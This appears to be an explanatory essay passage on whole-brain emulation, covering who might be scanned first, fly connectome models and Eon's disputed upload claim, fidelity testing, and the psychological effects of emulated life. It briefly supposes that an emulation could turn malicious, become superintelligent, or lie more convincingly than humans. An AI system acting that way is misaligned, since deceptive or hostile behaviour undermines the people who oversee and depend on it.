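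Wealthy buyers can pay for the computer as well as the scan. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges between $28,000 and $45,000, according to Costandi (2026) in *Afterlife*. If hardware costs $40,000 an hour, even the higher fee would pay for little more than an hour of emulation, so ordinary cryonics patients depend on someone else wanting to run them. Wealthy people are also more interested. In a survey reported by Fortune (2023), 41% of Americans in households earning over $250,000 said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19% of lower-income respondents.

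The best-known customer so far is Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI. In 2018 he paid a $10,000 deposit to become the 25th person on the waiting list of Nectome, a brain preservation company. He wants the procedure minutes after his death. Rich buyers have no reason to have it done earlier, so in practice most of them would be dying volunteers who have better doctors than the other volunteers.

Workers chosen for their skill would be the hardest to recruit, because an employer would want them in their prime. Hanson expected investors to look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay a loan. He told people who hoped to be copied many times to ask whether they valued life when it was hard and alien, learned new skills quickly, and got along with people like themselves.

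Healthy recruits would also have to accept a destructive scan. Teletransportation raises much the same question about survival, and in a survey of philosophers that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 35% thought a person would survive it and 40% thought the person would die. An employer recruiting healthy people would mostly be limited to those who believe they would survive the scan and are confident enough to stake their lives on it.

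### A proposal for choosing the first person

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) set out a detailed procedure for choosing whom to scan first. They think the choice matters enormously, and compare it to deciding what sort of god to have, because they believe an emulation would inevitably become superintelligent.

Feygin and colleagues begin with how people choose leaders. They reject a popular vote, noting that a US president need only meet requirements for age, residency and citizenship. They would prefer the competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom that people look for in a Supreme Court justice, but they also want someone who can do research, so they turn to the astronauts of Project Mercury and the programmes that followed it. Those astronauts were volunteers with long experience of fast aircraft and a background in science or engineering. NASA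 took nobody over 34 and gave recruits a year of preparation, including about 570 hours in the classroom. Feygin and colleagues would also use volunteers and prepare them at length, though mainly so that the staff can get to know the candidates and the candidates have time to back out. They suggest ages 21 to 65, taking the upper limit from the rule for pilots.

Feygin and colleagues' second precedent is the Human Genome Project, which recruited enough DNA donors to hide whose sequence was whose. It barred laboratory staff from donating because they might have felt pressured. Feygin and colleagues adopt this ban and extend it to the staff's close relatives. They admit that, unlike the genome donors, the person scanned would be known to everyone, including people violently opposed to creating artificial life.

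Feygin and colleagues model their handling of unknown risks on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. Researchers rigorously screened volunteers for its first trials. Feygin and colleagues would monitor the emulation and support the donor for as long as each lives. They would also consider asking the donor's family for consent, since the emulation will remember the family's secrets too.

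They want a donor who is kind, thinks well of humanity and dislikes conflict. On a standard list of ten human values, the donor should score high on achievement, stimulation, self-direction, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and low on power and tradition. They rank skill with people and a talent for finding new problems above the ability to solve set problems, which they expect software to supply. They would like to scan several people from different cultures, partly so that no donor has to go through the experience alone.

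Selection has three stages:

1. The project advertises as widely as possible, on social media and even billboards. Applicants give their age and medical history and write a short essay on why they want to do it.
2. Those who pass take tests of personality, values and intelligence. The tests are deliberately long and tedious, to put off the half-hearted, and staff help anyone who cannot read.
3. A small group lives with the researchers for as long as the budget allows, so that the staff can see how they really behave.

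The rules exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, stroke or dementia, and anyone convicted of a violent crime. They also exclude anyone with a diagnosis such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, or antisocial, narcissistic or borderline personality disorder.

### Would the proposal work?

Feygin and colleagues mostly assume that the donor survives. They plan lifelong support for donors and worry that one might later regret the decision. If scanning is destructive, it would kill a healthy 30-year-old who passed all three stages. The dead and the dying would lose least from it, but they would often be rejected for their age or brain health.

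The proposal's selection criteria also conflict. It calls for a worldwide search that makes allowances for people who can't read, but its conclusion requires the first person to have experience in AI research, and preferably to be one of a team of AI safety researchers who are all scanned together. Few such people exist, and those who know most about emulation would probably be advising the project or friends with someone on it, so the ban on staff would exclude some of the best candidates. An outside panel could address concerns about pressure and favouritism without a complete ban, but it couldn't make one small profession as diverse as the proposal aims for.

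The candidate's character also matters. The authors assume that the emulation starts out indistinguishable from the original, so a kind person yields a kind emulation. They also say that its own experiences will shape it, that it will become more intelligent than anyone can comprehend, and that it will quite probably turn malicious at some point because it cannot die. If all that is true, the original's good nature determines only how the emulation starts out. Good nature is also hard to measure. NASA could check whether a candidate could fly, but a candidate for emulation who wanted immortality badly enough could be charming for a year, and the people best at this are the ones the tests are supposed to catch.

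The largest gap is enforcement. Feygin and colleagues want humanity to choose "as a global community", but they name no body that would run the selection or stop a developer from ignoring it. Their precedents worked because one institution controlled access. NASA owned the spacecraft, and the guidance on DNA donors came from the US agencies running the genome project. With emulation, the developer would have that control. The procedure could still help a developer that wanted to choose well, or a government that made it a condition of funding.

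### Who would volunteer?

If nobody selects carefully, the first people scanned will be whoever volunteers. Some writers on AI safety fear that these will be callous people who want power. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues tested part of this idea in *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), using 1,007 English-speaking adults from an online research panel. Participants filled in personality questionnaires and then read a story about a scientist who uploads his own mind without waiting for permits, leaving his body dead on the floor. They rated his decision on nine items, such as whether he had acted morally and whether he should be punished.

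Approval correlated weakly with Machiavellianism (0.18), a calculating and manipulative outlook, and with psychopathy (0.15), but not with narcissism. Machiavellianism accounted for about 3% of the variation in approval. Sexual disgust was a stronger predictor, at −0.32. The team had preregistered a prediction about psychopathy, but it did not hold up well when they adjusted their statistical model. They substituted Machiavellianism afterwards, so that result is exploratory, although the paper's abstract presents it as preregistered.

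A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. If only the most approving 1% of people volunteered, and both traits follow a bell curve, the average volunteer would be only about half a standard deviation more Machiavellian than the average person. But a group of ten volunteers would have about a 43% chance of including someone from the most Machiavellian 2% of the population, compared with about 18% for ten randomly chosen people. Screening for this trait would be worthwhile because one person might be copied many times.

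This calculation treats approval as willingness to volunteer, but someone may think the scientist did nothing wrong and have no wish to follow him. Gillett and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They recruited 1,478 US internet users through classified advertisements that mentioned "brain freezing". Of these, 20% said they were interested in signing up for cryopreservation and 6% said they intended to have it, but 81% of that 6% had taken no formal step, which leaves about 1% who had. If all American adults were like them, close to three million people would have begun making arrangements, about a thousand times the number who had actually signed up. Part of the difference must come from who answers such advertisements, but most of it is probably because many people who like the idea never do the paperwork.

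Men are consistently more willing than women. In a YouGov poll of 5,153 people for Theos and the Faraday Institute's *Scientific Immortality* (2022), 25% of men and 12% of women said they would like to live forever if scientists could arrange it. Younger people were keener than older ones.

Religion probably matters too, though less clearly. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, used the same 1,007 people and found that those who did not believe in an afterlife rated the scientist's decision at 4.58 out of 7 on average, while believers rated it at 3.91. But Gillett and colleagues found no significant link between wanting cryopreservation and either disbelief in an afterlife or fear of death. The people most interested in cryopreservation wanted a longer life or were curious about the future.

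### The first ten and the first hundred

By Schons's figures, mapping each further brain would cost tens of billions of dollars, so mapping a hundred originals would cost more than a trillion. There may be only ten originals for a long time. The table gives a best guess at who they would be, based on what each kind of developer wants and who is available to it.

| Developer | First ten originals | First hundred |
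|---|---|---|
| Company selling survival | Very rich, mostly male, many of them old | Slightly less rich, otherwise much the same |
| Medical research programme | Dying patients and brain donors, older than average but otherwise fairly ordinary | Close to the older public, if the programme recruits for variety |
| Employer | Leaders in a few trades who will accept hard terms | May never exist, since copies cost less than new scans |
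| State or army | Trusted officers and specialists of one nationality | More occupations, the same loyalties |
| AI safety project | Researchers, several of whom already know one another | Still largely one profession |

A group of ten could be unrepresentative by chance. Scanning a hundred people would even that out, but it wouldn't correct for a skewed pool. If a survival company drew its clients from people like those in Marty's survey, eight or nine of the first ten would be men, as would about 85 of the first hundred.

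How skewed the group is depends more on the developer than on the volunteers. Twelve per cent of women is millions of people, so even if only one in a thousand of them meant it, a programme could find five women for its first ten scans. The medical programme is the most likely to try, because research ethics committees already ask who takes part in a trial and why. The employer would have the least typical group, since it would look for people who combine exceptional ability with an exceptional willingness to put up with hardship. The state's group might look more normal on a personality test, but every member would have passed a check for loyalty to the organisation that controls the computer.

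## Would an early emulation act like the person who was scanned?

The choice of whom to scan matters only if the emulation acts like that person. The argument that it would is fairly persuasive, but nobody can test it on a human yet. Fruit flies are the best substitute, and several groups have now run models of a whole fly brain.

### The argument from porting

Hanson's 1994 essay gives the argument in four steps:

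1. A brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, which have limited internal states and affect one another in a limited number of ways.
2. Scientists can find a good enough model of how each unit changes in response to what reaches it, without knowing what the unit is for.
3. Technicians can record every unit in one brain, with its state and connections, and engineers can then put the models together in the same arrangement.
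4. Given the same inputs, the whole model will produce the same general sort of behaviour as the brain, though not every detail.

Porting a mind in this way requires engineers to understand how cells and synapses behave, but not how the mind works. Hanson gives two reasons to expect that good enough models exist. Ordinary physical effects are local and finite, so a synapse's behavior can't depend on unlimited detail from across the brain. Brains are also stable, since people lose neurons, drink coffee and run fevers and remain the same person.

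The argument's weak point is the phrase "good enough". A model of a synapse is good enough if the brain built from it behaves properly, so an engineer can't use the argument to decide in advance when to stop adding detail.

Readers of the 2026 essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagreed about how accurately a brain must be emulated. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off the numbers, and thought brains should be at least as robust. Another replied that those errors are mostly independent, whereas a missing chemical signal affects the whole brain in the same direction. This reader gave the example of LSD, which can transform someone's experience with roughly a microgram in the brain, or about ten molecules per synapse by the reader's estimate. A third noted that LSD also changes small groups of neurons in a dish,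 so comparing the emulation with living tissue would reveal this kind of error early. However, such comparisons would only cover the signals that somebody thinks to test.

### How a near miss could go wrong

Hanson wrote that an upload with no connection to the world would probably "go crazy or attempt suicide". He expected the same of most "proto-uploads", models that get some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions.

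He offered no evidence for this, but there is a little from medicine. Severe thyroid disease can cause depression and occasionally psychosis in people whose brains are otherwise healthy. But madness of this kind requires a brain that mostly works. A model with badly wrong settings would more likely stop firing or fire uncontrollably, as in a seizure, and its developer would notice at once. An emulation that talks sensibly while suffering would require a more accurate model, so it would come later, and its developer would be more likely to leave it running.

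Hormones are only part of the missing chemistry. Most brain models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of these signals. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. A common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory. An emulation with perfect wiring but the wrong amount of COMT could lose track of a long sentence. Geneticists have found hundreds of other variants that each affect intelligence slightly, so many omissions too small to notice individually could together make an emulation less intelligent than the person scanned.

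Scanning errors could do more specific damage. Proofreaders of a fly larva's connectome found that the software had missed synapses. Linssen and Koene argue that if synapses hold memories, such gaps could erase or distort them, as a head injury can. Random gaps might do little harm, because each memory probably involves many synapses. Software that kept missing the thinnest fibres would be more dangerous, since some kinds of neuron might lose most of their connections.

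Running the model also introduces errors. A computer advances the simulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons begin to fire together when they shouldn't. Shorter steps remove the problem, but halving their length roughly doubles the computation needed.

### What the fly model predicted

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain. They modeled every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit and took the wiring from the connectome. Software predicted from images of the brain which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse.

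Researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of a fly's brain and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube). MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the model's connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

Next they compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types triggered extension, so someone who guessed "no" every time would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

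A better sign was that the model correctly predicted something new. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal, and living flies responded the same way.

Some of the failures have likely explanations. The model's neurons do not fire without input, so an inhibitory neuron activated alone has nothing to inhibit. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably starts feeding by inhibiting neurons that suppress it. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding. Usnea seems to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

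All of these results are about how flies in general behave. The fly that supplied the map was dead, so the team had to test other flies. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the model resembled the mapped fly more than it resembled any other fly. The family of a scanned person would want to know whether the emulation resembled that person more than it resembled anyone else.

### Eon's fly

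Eon Systems gave this brain model a simulated body in March 2026. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust or sugar activates sensory neurons, and the brain model responds. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translates it into instructions such as walking forward, turning, grooming or eating. The body carries these out, which changes what it senses next.

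In Eon's simulation, the legs were moved by controllers that had already learned to imitate a walking fly, rather than by the brain model. A real fly uses some 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord for this, and Eon's model had none of them. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. Simulated vision had little effect on what the fly did, and hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing.

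That account is candid, but the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, had already announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly" on social media. He also claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but a reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work out what this meant. The share of predictions that held in 2024 was also 91%. The announcement reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives a figure of 95%, but explicitly for the earlier model, which had no body. Eon's technical account gives no score comparing the simulated fly's behaviour with a real fly's.

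Critics objected that the brain model played too small a part in the behaviour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script would have produced much the same video by making the simulated fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body programmed to balance and walk can turn even random signals into movement that looks like a fly's. The foundation wants evaluators to compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, and to give no credit just for reaching the food.

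These critics are not hostile to emulation. Koene, who co-wrote the paper on fidelity tests, works at Carboncopies. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon privately, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

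In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body, then trained the software between them until the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might make it walk too. One of the preprint's reviewers asked the team to check this by shuffling the worm's wiring. Another pointed out that worm circuits produce rhythms, which walking requires, so the result may not be complete nonsense. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin.

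### Does the wiring matter?

By October 2026 another group had run the missing comparison. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) used a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 units and no training. The simulated flies searched nine arenas and reached 95% of the 32 odour sources. When the team kept each neuron's number of connections but shuffled which neurons it connected to, the flies reached 18%.

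So the wiring matters, but the task requires very little of it. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the left and right and turns the body, while the brain supplies only a single number for how attractive the smell is. In a simpler arena, the team disabled the mushroom body, the fly's centre for odour memory, and the flies found none of the food. When the team then fixed the attractiveness at a constant value, the flies found all of it again. Since a constant could replace about 4,600 neurons in this task, success in finding food is little evidence that those neurons behaved realistically.

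Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 known pathways without the body, using criteria set in advance, and seven passed. With the body, a steering neuron that turns living flies towards its own side turned the simulated fly the other way. Steering seems to work by reducing activity on one side, but the simulated network had no background activity to reduce. Once the team supplied background input, the fly turned correctly. Even with every connection in place, a command in a human emulation could likewise produce the opposite of its normal effect.

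A map of a male fly published in September 2026 also covers both the brain and the nerve cord, so modellers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that move the legs. It has 166,700 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies, and took an estimated 44 person-years to proofread, but only 40.1% of its synaptic connections have proofread neurons at both ends. A comparison with the female map found 8,069 types of neuron that look the same in both sexes and 498 that differ or occur in only one. Because flies have so much in common, a model could behave like a normal fly without reproducing what was particular to the fly that was mapped.

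### Teaching a model fly

Unlike Eon's fly, some later models had synapses that could change. Minnick and colleagues let a punishment signal weaken certain synapses in the mushroom body while their flies searched. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did.

The simulated flies had not learned to connect the odour with the punishment, because those that received the punishment signal with no odour present avoided the odour just as well. About two-thirds of the model's odour-coding cells were firing with or without an odour, while in living flies only 5 to 10% respond to one. After the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the simulated flies learned only when punishment and odour came together.

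In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) added learning to the 2024 model. Pairing an odour with punishment cut the response of approach-promoting neurons to that odour from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while responses to other odours changed little. The model then learned to avoid a second odour about 85% as strongly as a model with no earlier training did, and kept most of what it had learned about the first.

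Asis also compared two learning rules. Under both, punishment slowed the simulated fly from 2.14 millimetres per second to about 0.2. He then reversed the order, giving the punishment signal before the odour, which should undo the learning. The rule that took timing into account restored about 97% of the original speed in each of four cycles. With the rule that could only weaken synapses, the fly recovered once, to 0.95 millimetres per second, and then stayed below 0.32. A human emulation with the wrong rule might pass every test on its first day but later be unable to get over a bad experience.

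Asis had to write the learning rules by hand, inject the punishment signal directly, reverse the effect of 44 neurons and make one set of connections eight times stronger. Some results also depended on whether he included weak connections. Without them, learning the second odour damaged the first memory more than an equal period of rest did, but with them it did less damage than rest. He couldn't test learning from rewards, because sugar activated none of the model's 307 reward neurons.

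In both studies the model learned something new, but neither study recovered a memory that the scanned fly had formed during its life. The fly work therefore provides no evidence yet that an emulation can recover memories from the scanned brain, which is the ability a human emulation needs most.

### How to test a human emulation

Linssen and Koene propose comparing the original person and the emulation on the same large set of tests. The emulation's results should match the original's, so if the original was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. Memory tests would range from holding a sequence of letters in mind to recalling events from the original's life. Skill tests would cover planning, language, dexterity and the original's occupation. They would also use personality questionnaires, and they suggest testing soon after the emulation starts, because becoming an emulation might change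 someone.

There is no standard set of tests for whether an emulation acts like the person who was scanned. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks agreed criteria. On their own scale, they give the highest marks to models that cope with unfamiliar situations and learn over years, and both abilities would be hard to check in an emulation's first week.

If scanning destroys the brain, the team must test the original person beforehand, preferably twice, to find out how consistent his results are. A dying volunteer may be exhausted or on strong painkillers by then, which could affect the results. Someone already in cryonic storage can't take the tests, so the emulation can only be compared with letters, videos and other people's recollections.

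Relatives could notice things that no questionnaire covers, such as how the original tells a story or avoids an argument. But a widow might badly want the emulation to be her husband, or might have decided in advance that it couldn't be. A fairer test would show her unlabelled answers given by her husband before the scan, by the emulation, and by a language model trained on his emails. The questions should include some about things he never wrote down. If she could pick out the language model's answers but couldn't tell the other two sets apart, that would be good evidence that the emulation acts like him.

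People aren't perfectly consistent, so the fair comparison is with the original's agreement with himself. Suppose he answers 200 questions, and after two weeks he repeats 80% of his answers. The emulation matches 72% of them. Its score is then:

0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90

Whether a score of 0.90 is impressive depends largely on the questions. If a stranger of the same age and background would have matched 60% of the answers, the original's individuality accounts for only the 20 points between 60 and 80, and the emulation has captured 12 of them, or 60%. The score is also subject to chance. With 200 questions, and treating the two percentages as independent, the true value could plausibly be anything from about 0.8 to 1.0.

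The score also counts every answer equally, so an emulation that has stopped caring about his daughter could score the same as the original, who wavered only over restaurants and television. A questionnaire also wouldn't reveal a faulty learning rule. Tests of ability can miss changes in character too. Some people with damage to the front of the brain do well on intelligence tests but behave quite unlike themselves at home. An employer who wanted a good lawyer might check only the emulation's legal work.

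A developer can check an emulation in a way that is impossible with a person, by restarting the same saved state with shorter time steps or more precise numbers and asking the same questions. If the answers change systematically, the coarser settings were not accurate enough. If they don't, the software is probably running the model properly, though the model itself may still be wrong. Testing the model would require comparing the emulation's internal activity with recordings from the scanned person's brain, which will be scarce.

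None of these tests would settle whether an emulation is conscious, since it could behave exactly like the original without feeling anything.

### Cheaper emulations

A more accurate emulation costs more to run. A developer can save computing by using longer time steps, simpler neurons or less precise numbers, and Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality. The earlier estimate for the simplest neurons was about $350 million for a year of life. Halving the time step would double the computing, so a client would get only six months for the same money.

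Linssen and Koene worry that only the rich could afford good emulations. Cheaper ones might be mentally impaired or develop disorders that don't exist in nature. Expensive ones might run faster and earn more, which would widen the gap between rich and poor. Competition could bring prices down, but an emulation designed for one company's hardware might be unable to move to another's. All of this concerns a market that doesn't exist, and it assumes that emulation becomes common.

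The first people to buy their own emulations will all be rich, so the people most at risk of being emulated inaccurately early on are those whose emulations someone else pays for. An employer has reason to pay for accuracy only where it affects the work. An emulation could draft excellent contracts after losing its enjoyment of music or its memories of its mother, and an employer might never check for either loss.

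Some of this damage would be reversible. If the scan is good, the operator can start again on better hardware, though the emulation loses the memories it has formed since it began running. Damage from a poor scan is permanent, because the brain no longer exists to be rescanned. Linssen and Koene suggest setting legal minimum standards for fidelity and making operators liable for defects caused by the upload or by running an emulation too cheaply. To enforce either, a regulator would need agreed tests, some of which would have to be done while the original person was still alive.

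## What would life as an emulation do to a human mind?

An emulation could pass every test on its first day and still be a noticeably different person a year later, because its life would be so unlike the original's. We assume here that the brain model is accurate, so any change comes from the emulation's circumstances. It would have a new body or none, poor senses, few companions and little privacy, and it would depend completely on whoever ran the computer. It might also think faster than everyone else and live far longer. People have experienced parts of this life in laboratories, polar stations, prisons and virtual reality, though nobody has experienced all of it.

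### Missing senses

The easiest way to deal with an emulation's senses would be to omit them and leave the sensory neurons silent. The Conversation's *Silicon soul* points out, however, that most of the brain processes information from the senses, especially vision. It cites experiments by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who paid students generously to lie still around the clock with their senses muffled.

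*Effects of decreased variation in the sensory environment* (1954) describes an experiment by Hebb's colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a lit cubicle, wearing goggles that let in light but no shapes and gloves with cardboard cuffs that limited touch. Few lasted more than two or three days. The students found it hard to follow a train of thought, and many had hallucinations, ranging from simple patterns to whole scenes.

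The students' expectations may have caused some of this. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, put 20 men, one at a time, in an ordinary room for four hours without sensory deprivation. Half of them had first signed a release form, seen a tray of emergency drugs and learned where the "panic button" was. These men showed more of the usual deprivation symptoms than the others. An emulation that had read about emulations going mad might react the same way.

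A completely disconnected emulation would be worse off than Hebb's students, who could still feel their own bodies and ask to leave. But a developer would save little money by leaving out a simulated body and world. By one rough estimate, simulating both convincingly for all the senses would take less than a thousandth of the computing that the brain needs, even if its neurons are modelled simply. Disconnection is more likely to happen by accident. If an operator left an emulation running at a thousand times human speed with no input for five minutes, it would experience about 83 hours of nothing, which is longer than most of the students could stand.

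Poor senses are a more likely problem for an emulation than missing ones. Video games already provide usable sight and sound, but touch is harder, and eating combines taste, smell and texture, which nobody has simulated well together. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg warned that worlds like the online game Second Life might be too boring for an emulated mind.

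### A different body

Hanson thinks even very crude eyes and fingers could be enough for a life worth living, and that better artificial bodies would make emulations miss their old ones much less. The closest human comparison is probably locked-in syndrome, in which people are awake and can think but can move little except their eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 65 whose answers they could use to judge well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had been locked in longer tended to be happier.

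This supports Hanson's view of crude fingers. It is weaker evidence about crude eyes, because most of these patients could see and hear normally. The unhappiest patients may not have answered, and many of those who did had relatives caring for them. Still, a healthy person imagining this condition would probably not guess that most people who have it call themselves happy.

People also accept a new body quickly. In *Illusory ownership of a virtual child body causes overestimation of object sizes and implicit attitude changes* (2013), Banakou, Groten and Slater gave 30 adults headsets and motion-tracking suits. Each person looked down and saw either the body of a four-year-old or an adult body shrunk to the same height. When the virtual body moved with them, they felt that it was theirs. People in both bodies overestimated the size of objects, but they did so more in the child's. After being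 in the child's body, they were also quicker to associate themselves with childlike qualities.

The illusion lasted minutes, and each person still had a heartbeat, a stomach and a sense of balance throughout. An emulation would get all of those signals from software, and it couldn't end the experience by taking off a headset. It might need weeks of practice just to walk. But the experiment suggests that a developer who chose an emulation's body would also influence how it thought of itself. A company that gave its emulated lawyer a cartoon face to reassure clients could make her less sure of her own authority.

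### A very small society

The first few emulations might have only one another, the staff and perhaps some relatives for company. Winter crews at Antarctic stations offer a comparison, since they can't leave for months. *Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica* (Palinkas et al., 2004) reports on interviews with 313 men and women at the end of a winter at two American stations. About 5% met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, most often a mood, adjustment or sleep disorder. All of them had passed a psychological screening before they went.

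In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. According to *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014), one man reported symptoms of depression in more than 90% of weeks, and another slept badly for most of the mission. Two showed no problems. The crew reported conflicts with mission control about five times as often as conflicts with one another. This should interest developers, because they would have a role like mission control's in an emulation's life.

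These results are fairly encouraging for a small group of carefully chosen emulations with work to do. However, the crews were volunteers who kept their own bodies and knew when they would go home. An emulation may have no home to go back to, since the original's house and bank account may belong to the heirs.

A lone emulation that staff visit only to run tests would live in conditions somewhat like solitary confinement. *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (Haney, 2003) reports interviews with 100 randomly chosen prisoners in an isolation unit in California. Ninety-one per cent described anxiety, 77% chronic depression and 41% hallucinations. The study had no comparison group, and some of the men would have had these problems in any prison.

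O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2013) did use comparison groups in *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation*. They tested 247 male prisoners in Colorado repeatedly over a year, some in isolation and others not, and most of those in isolation did not get worse. Critics reply that many of the men had already spent time in isolation before the first test, and that some of the comparison group were isolated during the study. The two studies therefore don't settle how much isolation harms an average prisoner, though few researchers doubt that it badly harms some. Prisoners are also a poor match for an emulation in one respect, because they often have long histories of violence or mental illness, whereas a developer would probably have screened its original for both.

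### Watched by the people it depends on

An operator can record everything an emulation does and much of what happens in its brain. At first the recordings would be nearly unreadable, as a connectome is now, but they would stay on file as methods for reading them improved. Hanson expects that emulations will eventually be able to read the surface of one another's thoughts by putting matching parts of their brains into matching states. His 1994 essay adds two reasons for mistrust. Emulations might have more conscious control over their faces than people do, which would make their lies harder to detect. And someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence.

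The emulation would also have trouble knowing what was real. In Hanson's mature em world, emulations agree to occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. Those in strange situations suspect a test and behave especially loyally. For the first emulation, every situation would be strange. It might wonder whether the daughter it saw on the screen was real or part of the experiment. If a developer ran even one such test and admitted it, the emulation would find every later reassurance harder to believe. Constant suspicion would also make its good behaviour weaker evidence of its character.

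The first emulation would also be at a disadvantage because, unlike later ones, it would have no predecessor to watch or question. The emulations Hanson describes can see roughly what their own future holds by watching older copies who do the same job. If the first emulation felt flat and distant in its third month, neither it nor its doctors could tell whether this was grief for its old life, a normal stage that would pass, or a fault in the brain model.

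### Living at a different speed

The table shows how long a sentence, a phone call and a court case would seem to last to an emulation running at different speeds. The slowest speed in the table is close to that of the Fudan simulation, and five times human speed is the upper end of the sceptical estimate for an early emulation.

| Speed-up | Three-second sentence | Five-minute call | Two-year court case |
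|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds | about a week |
| 1 | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 years |
| 5 | 15 seconds | 25 minutes | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 50 minutes | 83 hours | 2,000 years |

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could write a long letter in the time a human takes to say good morning. Hanson notes that other computers would also seem slower to it, and that the Earth would feel bigger because messages would seem to take longer to cross it. A robot arm that took one second to reach for a cup would seem to take 17 minutes. He suggests giving the emulation a smaller body to match its faster mind. By his estimate, an emulation about 260 times faster than a human could control a body 7 millimetres tall, which would use 16 watts and glow in air. To feel at home, it might live among tiny trees under an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day.

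A fast emulation can stay close to its family only by running slowly most of the time, because slowing down just for visits would leave long waits between them. Suppose an emulation runs at human speed for the one hour each week when its daughter visits, and at a thousand times human speed otherwise. The visits feel normal, but the emulation experiences 19 years between them. At five times human speed, it would experience five weeks.

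Fast emulations would mostly talk to one another, and they would have to live close together. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. This fits a reaction time of a tenth of a second as they experience it, or a ten-thousandth of a second of outside time, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. *Henson On Ems* discusses a more extreme picture by the writer Keith Henson, in which emulations run a million times faster than humans. If they tolerate a conversational delay of two experienced seconds, each community would fit inside a sphere 300 metres in radius, and humanity's descendants would split into separate cultures.

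Henson's spheres hold some 30 million emulations each, so nobody in them needs to be lonely. Isolation could be much worse during the transition period. Ten emulations running together at a thousand times human speed would experience the full length of the Mars-500 mission in half a day, and a thousand years of confinement with each other in a year.

Fortunately, there are good reasons to run the first emulations near human speed. Computing costs rise with speed, although AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a fast emulation needs about as much memory as a slow one. If human speed takes 20,000 GPUs, a thousand times human speed would take 20 million, about half the high-end AI chips that forecasters expected to exist at the end of 2026. Communication delays between processors might also make that speed impossible. Hanson adds that early emulations would work with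 ordinary people and with machinery built for human speeds, so extra speed might not be worth its cost.

Some uses would still favour moderate speed. *Fast Em Bosses* argues that managers would run faster than the people they coordinate, and that emulations would speed up for sleep and leisure to spend less time away from work. At five times human speed, eight hours of sleep takes 96 minutes. An emulation that sped up only for sleep would live about 16 months for every year its family lived, which is probably tolerable for a while. After 30 years, it would be a decade older than a spouse who was once the same age.

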